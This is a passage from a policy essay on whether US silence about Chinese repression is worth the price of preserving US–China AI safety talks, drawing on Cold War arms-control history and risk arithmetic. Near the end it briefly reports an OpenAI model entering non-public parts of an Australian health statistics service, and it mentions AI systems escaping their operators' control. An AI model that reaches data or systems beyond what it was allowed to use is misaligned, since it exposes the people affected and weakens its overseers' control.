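Arbatov wanted better terms, so he had a reason to emphasize the terms. Anger about Sakharov may also explain why Brezhnev rejected the proposals so harshly and offered nothing in return. TIME's *Carter’s China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* listed the Kremlin's annoyance over human rights among the reasons the talks had been slow.

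But Moscow also had a reason to exaggerate the danger that human rights criticism posed to arms control. In May 1977 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, sent its ambassadors more than 20 pages of instructions, excerpted in the Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet ambassadors on human rights* (1977). The ambassadors were to tell foreigners that human rights campaigns could not shake the socialist system but could harm détente. An American who warned that criticism would ruin arms control was therefore repeating a Soviet talking point, whether or not the warning was true.

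Carter kept raising individual cases. In July 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years, but Vance still met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva that week to work on the SALT II treaty. In April 1979 Moscow exchanged five prisoners for two convicted Soviet spies. Two of the five, Georgy Vins and Valentyn Moroz, were on the list that Sakharov had sent to Carter. On 18 June, Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna.

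The SALT II treaty never took effect, because Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. In January 1980 Soviet authorities banished Sakharov to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and emigration soon collapsed. Kissinger was right that dissidents suffer when relations break down, but the invasion did far more damage to relations than Carter's letters.

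### Reagan, Shultz and the 1987 treaty

Ronald Reagan's first years in office were bad for both arms control and emigration. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983 over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, not over the treatment of prisoners. One of the few human rights successes came from a private request. Two Pentecostal families had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978. In February 1983 Reagan asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to let them emigrate and promised not to boast about it, and they left within months.

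George Shultz, now secretary of state, raised human rights in his meetings with Soviet leaders alongside arms control, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. He did not require progress on one subject before discussing the others. Schifter describes taking a list of Jews whom Moscow had refused permission to leave for Israel to the Soviet emigration office in 1987, shortly before a September meeting on arms control in Washington. Officials there would not discuss it. He then told the Foreign Ministry that Shultz would certainly raise the matter with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The next day, a ministry official met him at the airport and asked for the list. Two months later, many of the people on it had exit permits, including the campaigners Ida Nudel and Vladimir Slepak.

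On 6 December 1987, about 250,000 people marched in Washington for Soviet Jews. Two days later, in the same city, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

Schifter calls the later exodus the direct result of American concern. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* puts it at 213,042 people in 1990 alone. American concern probably doesn't explain all of it, since Reagan had been pressing Moscow for almost six years by the end of 1986, and only about 900 Jews left that year. The larger change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, open up the economy and win over educated people against officials who resisted reform. In December 1986 he telephoned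 Sakharov to say he could come home. Gorbachev would probably have freed many prisoners even if Shultz had never mentioned them.

American pressure still seems to partly explain who was released and when. Nudel and Slepak had waited many years to leave, and did so soon after Schifter handed over his list. Snyder's account is also consistent with Gorbachev having his own aims. A reformer who wanted Western trust could learn from the campaigners which releases would help him earn it.

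### Can a state that silences its citizens keep a treaty?

Kissinger expected Moscow to keep agreements that served its interests, but Sakharov thought that was not enough. In 1973 he warned that a closed country can hide its actions from its neighbours, which makes it dangerous when it is heavily armed. Its citizens cannot expose a broken promise or vote out the people who broke it. He welcomed arms talks in an appeal printed in The Nation's *Human Detente*, and he did not want disarmament to wait for the Soviet Union to become a democracy. But he told Newsweek in February 1977 that arms talks and human rights were "two indissoluble component parts" of the struggle for security.

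The history of the treaties supports Kissinger's view where satellites could check compliance. The Soviet Union broadly kept to the numerical limits in the SALT agreements while jailing the Helsinki monitors. American satellites found the radar it built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

Andrei Sakharov argued that disarmament requires an open society with freedom of information, and the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme supports his argument. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979, while negotiators were finishing SALT II, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,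 admitted the military was responsible. A local doctor or journalist who was free to speak might have exposed the programme in 1979.

Sakharov's release may have helped arms control a little. In February 1987 he told a conference in Moscow that Gorbachev should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, which cleared the way for the December treaty. Others had given Gorbachev the same advice, but few of them knew as much about nuclear weapons as Sakharov did.

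### What carries over to AI

Moscow did not abandon nuclear talks over American criticism of how it treated prisoners in any of these four episodes. This is evidence against the claim that cooperation on a shared danger requires silence. In the earlier model, q, the chance that criticism ends the cooperation, was low. It may be higher for AI. Soviet leaders knew what American missiles could do to them, whereas Beijing has had an incident channel for less than three months and may not yet value it as highly as Moscow valued nuclear talks.

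Sakharov's worry applies more strongly to AI than it did to missiles. An inspector can watch a crane cut up a missile, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and its dangerous abilities may not show from outside. AI is closer to anthrax in this respect. The incident channel is meant for accidents like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but Beijing can report only what its officials learn and are willing to admit. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Engineers who expect the same treatment may not report an AI accident.

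China has no movement like the one that wrote to Carter. Liu Xiaobo and others tried to start something similar in 2008 with Charter 08, a call for democracy. They modelled it on Charter 77, a Czechoslovak manifesto that had appealed to the Helsinki promises. Police detained Liu two days before the planned publication of Charter 08, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Online censorship now makes it much harder for such a group to form or to reach foreigners. The two UN resolutions on AI contain some relevant language, but unlike the Helsinki Act, they do not require governments to meet regularly and answer for their conduct.

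Trade also put the United States in a stronger position against the Soviet Union than it does against China. The United States bought little that it needed from the Soviet Union, which wanted American grain, technology and credit, so losing the 1972 trade agreement did the United States little harm. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to the leverage China has through rare earths.

The Cold War also offers little guidance for a president who does not want to press on human rights. Carter and Reagan both pressed Moscow, and even Kissinger defended private appeals. Jackson showed that Congress could act against a reluctant administration, but he had leverage because Moscow could not get normal tariffs without congressional approval. China's trade status no longer depends on such a vote.

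## Whether silence could be worth its price, and how to avoid paying it

A president who would rather not press China on human rights can defend that choice without being indifferent to prisoners. The defence has four premises:

1. AI could kill everyone or permanently take power away from people.
2. Cooperation between the United States and China would make this less likely.
3. The two governments can cooperate only if each stays silent about the other's repression.
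4. The silence does less harm than the cooperation prevents.

If all four are true, criticism is a bad policy even for the prisoners, who would die along with everyone else.

### The danger, and what cooperation can do about it

The first premise does not require a catastrophe to be likely. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10%. That is one person's judgement, and analysts ABC interviewed disagreed about the odds, but even a 1% chance would be alarming. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there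 is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Nobody can show that the risk is negligible, so the first premise is hard to reject.

It is harder to tell how much cooperation would help. In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An agreement limiting AI development in both countries would make such a slowdown easier to keep up, but so far they have not agreed to any such limits. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

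The incident channel could still prevent a war. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who argues that the two governments lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond to one. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Agreeing on criteria would reduce that danger but would do little about a system that engineers in both countries had lost control of.

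Silence about Xinjiang would not remove the main obstacles to more ambitious cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Trump's objection is unrelated to Chinese sensitivity about prisoners.

### Whether cooperation requires silence

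Taken literally, the third premise is false. Biden raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong at the same meeting where he and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and nuclear talks with Moscow continued through years of American criticism. But someone who favours silence could make the weaker claim that criticism makes cooperation less likely or less useful. That is plausible, and the case for silence then depends on how large the effect is.

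The summer of 2026 offers some evidence that the two governments can quarrel openly and still agree to talk about AI. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) describes several disputes that followed Trump's visit to Beijing. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American researcher attending a conference at the Chinese government's invitation, and in August the State Department declared him wrongfully detained. In July Trump released intelligence intended to show that China had obtained the personal data of 220 million American voters, which Beijing called "malicious smears". The Treasury also targeted companies in China and Hong Kong for supporting Iran. Harding concludes that none of this caused a rupture between the leaders, and in September Xi came to Washington and agreed to the AI dialogue.

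Beijing probably found the accusation about voters at least as offensive as a paragraph about Uyghurs. But the administration had announced no specific penalty for it, so Beijing could ignore it.

This evidence is also limited because officials choose which criticisms to make, and they may have held back those that would have ended the talks. For example, Washington sanctioned a member of the Politburo over Xinjiang in July 2020 but has not done so since the official AI talks began. The evidence supports continuing the kinds of criticism that Beijing has already tolerated, but it is less useful for judging harsher measures.

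Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wrote in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that AI cannot be fully separated from the rest of the US–China relationship. He is probably right, but his main example is American export controls, and Beijing's suspension of climate talks in 2022 followed a visit to Taiwan. If chips and Taiwan are the main threats to the AI talks, a president who stops criticising repression gives up a lot to avoid a smaller threat.

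American officials have also secured the release of at least one prisoner during the present détente. Ezra Jin, the Zion Church pastor whose arrest Rubio had protested, returned to the United States on 4 July 2026, seven weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing. A few weeks later the administration lifted some of the Hong Kong sanctions and trade restrictions that dated from 2020, leaving 38 of 49 people under sanctions. Harding warns that if Washington appears to offer concessions for the release of Americans, Beijing may detain more of them. He does not claim that the administration lifted the restrictions in exchange for Jin's release, and the timing doesn't prove it.

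US officials could test how much public criticism Beijing would tolerate by naming one prisoner publicly, with the family's consent, just before a routine round of technical talks and seeing whether Beijing still sent its experts. If it did, they could go further next time. Losing one round would matter little while the dialogue is so new. Trying this during an AI emergency would be reckless, though, and a president would be sensible to postpone a speech on repression for a week while engineers contained an accident.

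### What silence would cost

A calculation by the philosopher Michael Huemer strongly supports the fourth premise. He supposes that humanity could last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has an expected loss of 100 million lives. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) used this to argue for watching everyone closely, including officials, in case technology one day lets any individual destroy the world. He saw no interesting case for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government.

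The same calculation could support silence, since even a few million people detained in Xinjiang would be a small number beside 100 million. It could also support almost any other concession. If Beijing demanded the return of every Chinese exile, and agreeing reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, by this logic Washington ought to agree. But the calculation could also count against concessions, because a policy that made permanent oppression slightly more likely would look as terrible as one that made extinction slightly more likely. With stakes this large, the result depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

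The numbers are smaller if we count only the eight billion people alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 of them on average. Foreign pressure usually frees prisoners a few at a time, so silence would still do more good if it reduced the risk by that much.

Some people regard rights as limits on what a government may do, rather than as quantities to add up. They might tolerate a president who says nothing about Xinjiang, because he is not detaining anyone there. They would find it harder to accept an end to the import ban, since Americans would then be buying goods made with forced labor.

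### Mutual tolerance as a catastrophic risk

Silence might also contribute to a catastrophe of its own. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin's death, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives. To last longer, such a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime will fall dangerously behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from those countries, which may weaken their belief.

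Caplan fears any movement towards world government because it could leave no freer country outside. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he asked people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

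In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts a permanent dystopia, a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", in the same category as human extinction. According to the EA Forum, he calls a dystopia "enforced" if only some of the people living under it want it. An enforced dystopia comes closest to what critics of mutual silence might fear, a world where a few governments use AI to stay in power and leave one another alone.

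AI could make such an order last longer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that totalitarian regimes have fallen because of foreign rivals, resistance at home and failed successions. A regime with much better AI than its rivals might defeat them, and surveillance could expose resistance before it grew. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, which would solve the problem of succession.

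A good reply to this argument is that two governments can keep quiet about each other's prisoners without uniting. The United States and China would still compete over chips and Taiwan, and a Chinese official could still study in a freer country and compare it with home. Caplan's reasoning depends on a freer country existing and on people hearing about it. A president's silence does little to change either. Closing a foreign broadcaster or sending exiles home does more. The comparison would also lose its force if the United States became much less free.

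The risk of stable totalitarianism may also be small. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, warned that a global totalitarian regime could last longer than any before it, but called one unlikely within a century or two, even if a world government existed. 80,000 Hours, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Caplan himself told readers who feared for their future because of his chapter that they were taking him too seriously.

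Caplan's 5% over a thousand years averages about 0.05% per decade, one two-hundredth of the Anthropic researcher's 10%. But that average may be misleading. Caplan made his estimate long before today's AI surveillance, and most of the danger could fall in the decades when governments first acquire such tools.

### How the verdict depends on the probabilities

A simple comparison brings these arguments together. Let *r* be the amount by which cooperation would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *s* the amount by which silence would raise the chance of cooperation. Let *t* be the amount by which silence would raise the chance of permanent oppression. If permanent oppression is as bad as extinction, silence is worth its price when

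s × r > t

The table starts from invented values and then changes them. In the starting case, the risk from AI is 10% and cooperation would cut it by a tenth, so r is 1 percentage point. The risk of permanent oppression is 1% and silence would increase it by a tenth, so t is 0.1 percentage points.

| Assumption | Benefit of silence, in points | Harm of silence, in points | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
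| Cooperation is certain with silence and impossible without it (s = 1) | 1 | 0.1 | Silence |
| Silence makes cooperation only 5 points more likely (s = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | Criticism |
| s = 0.05, and silence adds only a hundredth to the risk of oppression | 0.05 | 0.01 | Silence |
| As in the row above, but cooperation cuts the AI risk by only a hundredth | 0.005 | 0.01 | Criticism |

With the starting values of r and t, silence is worthwhile only if it makes cooperation at least 10 percentage points more likely. The table leaves out the prisoners whom criticism might have freed. On these figures they make little difference, because even the smallest benefit in the table, 0.005 percentage points, is equivalent to 400,000 people alive today.

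All of these rows are defensible, but s is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate because officials can observe how Beijing reacts to criticism. So far it has reacted mildly, which suggests that s is small. The benefit of a hotline alone may also be closer to the value in the last row than to the value in the first. Silence could even increase the risk from AI if it made censorship easier, because engineers who fear the police may not report an accident.

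### Narrow talks and separate staff

If the talks did not depend on silence about repression, governments would not have to choose between cooperating and speaking out, and, as the earlier model showed, the value of the talks would no longer be a reason for silence. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary from July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose talks that would suit this purpose. Technical experts from each government would meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing risks. The talks would cover hacking, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple essential infrastructure.

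Under this plan, the experts would not negotiate. Each government would decide on its own safety measures rather than adopt them in return for the other's, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Since the governments would not be exchanging concessions, neither could offer to drop a sanction. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models. They do not mention human rights measures, but the same rule would exclude those too.

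But narrow talks may achieve less. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Such limits could reduce the risk much more than exchanging testing methods would, but each government would want something in return. McGuire would still keep export controls out of the talks, and he thinks Washington could tighten them without preventing cooperation on safety.

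Choosing whom to send is also difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Geneva talks failed partly because Washington sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. They had heard rumours that Beijing might next send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, and they recommend that Washington match any such figure by sending senior officials as well as experts. But senior officials can trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, so Washington could have them open each round and then leave the experts to meet without them.

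Nothing the United States arranges can stop Beijing from cancelling all talks at once, as it cancelled several kinds in 2022. Keeping AI safety talks separate from criticism of repression also depends on the president, who can overrule any delegation.

Refusing to hold talks would remove this source of leverage, but it would not bring criticism back, since Washington was already saying much less about Chinese repression in 2025, when there were no AI talks. Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, comes closer to opposing the talks than the Brookings authors do. He wants officials to doubt that guardrails they cannot verify or enforce will constrain China, but he does not tell them to avoid talks.

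### Laws, published agendas and the new Congress

Sanctions fixed by law are harder to trade away, though a president can still enforce them slowly or hardly at all. But Beijing has little reason to free anyone if nobody in Washington can lift the sanctions in return. The Jackson–Vanik amendment dealt with this by letting the president waive its higher tariffs and its ban on credits for a year at a time.

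Congress could make weak enforcement more visible by requiring customs to publish how many staff work on forced-labour cases, or by setting deadlines for sanctions decisions. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January. They would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to pass such a law, but they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without either. A committee could demand the records of measures that officials shelved in 2025 and 2026. Those records might show whether anyone gave the AI talks as a reason. The administration would probably resist, and a court fight could take years.

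The new majority may have other priorities. Harding reports that the outgoing Congress was already considering several bills to limit sales of advanced chips to China and stop smuggling. CNA lists the changing politics in Washington as one thing that could strain the détente. If Congress does take up human rights, Beijing's response will be better evidence of what the AI talks can withstand.

Publishing an agenda for each round and a summary afterwards would help outsiders notice when an unrelated subject comes up. At present even the subject matter is unclear. EconoTimes reports that Bessent expected to discuss checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. But a tacit bargain would never appear on an agenda, and officials could arrange an explicit one in a private call. Congress could require the head of the American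 delegation to certify after each round that nobody had discussed a human rights measure. Officials could still lie, but signing a false statement would be riskier than leaving something out of a press release.

### What to report and what to research

The incident channel needs a definition of "incident" that excludes speech. For example, the governments could limit it to cases where an AI system escapes its operators' control, breaks into a computer network, or causes or nearly causes deaths or serious physical damage. That definition would exclude a chatbot that argued for Taiwan's independence, but it would cover an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, even though the company found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed.

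Some cases would still be difficult. A faked video of a president ordering a missile attack is speech, but it could start a war. The governments could use the channel to tell each other that the video was false, without asking who had made it. Beijing might also describe a protest organised with AI as an attack on infrastructure. The definition would not stop Beijing from sending such a message, but it would give American officials a simple reason not to help.

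Joint research also needs limits, because some safety techniques help censors. A useful rule would be to share tests of what a model can do and ways of containing it, but not methods for making filters harder for users to defeat. This would rule out part of the Brookings plan, in which MacCarthy and Schonander suggest joint work on the security of open models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If Chinese engineers learned to make safeguards permanent, they could make censorship permanent too. But the same work might stop a terrorist from removing a model's refusal to help with weapons, so a flat ban would have a real drawback. Governments also cannot control what researchers publish openly.

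### Third countries and the Manchester Compact

Other governments could keep criticising even if Washington and Beijing stopped. Human Rights Watch wants democracies that respect rights to form an alliance and seek members beyond the usual Western countries. They could make trade and security agreements conditional on human rights, vote together at the UN and help fund the UN's independent investigators. Chinese readers might also react less negatively to criticism from such countries than to criticism from the United States.

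But smaller countries have more to fear from retaliation. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating the UN's Xinjiang report, although Washington supported the debate. An alliance could compensate members that lost trade, but the allies would have to agree in advance on who would pay.

Britain could belong to such an alliance, but it also hopes to bring the US and China together. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work;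 and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". The text does not mention governments that use AI against their own people.

A wider agreement could make the bilateral talks less fragile. If incident reports also went to a group of countries, Beijing could not cut off warnings just by ending its dialogue with Washington. Independent checks on developers would also give outsiders some information that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled.

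But the G20 normally works by consensus, so China could block any clause on surveillance. According to Harding, China had recently prevented the group's finance ministers from issuing a joint statement, because it alone objected to wording on trade and critical minerals. Trump may be as large an obstacle, since he opposes global rules on AI.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". A broker has its own reason to avoid offending either side, so the Compact could make Britain quieter about Xinjiang and American deportations. Burnham said when he proposed the Compact that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. Beijing would find it hard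 to sign an agreement containing that phrase, so British negotiators will have to decide whether to keep it.
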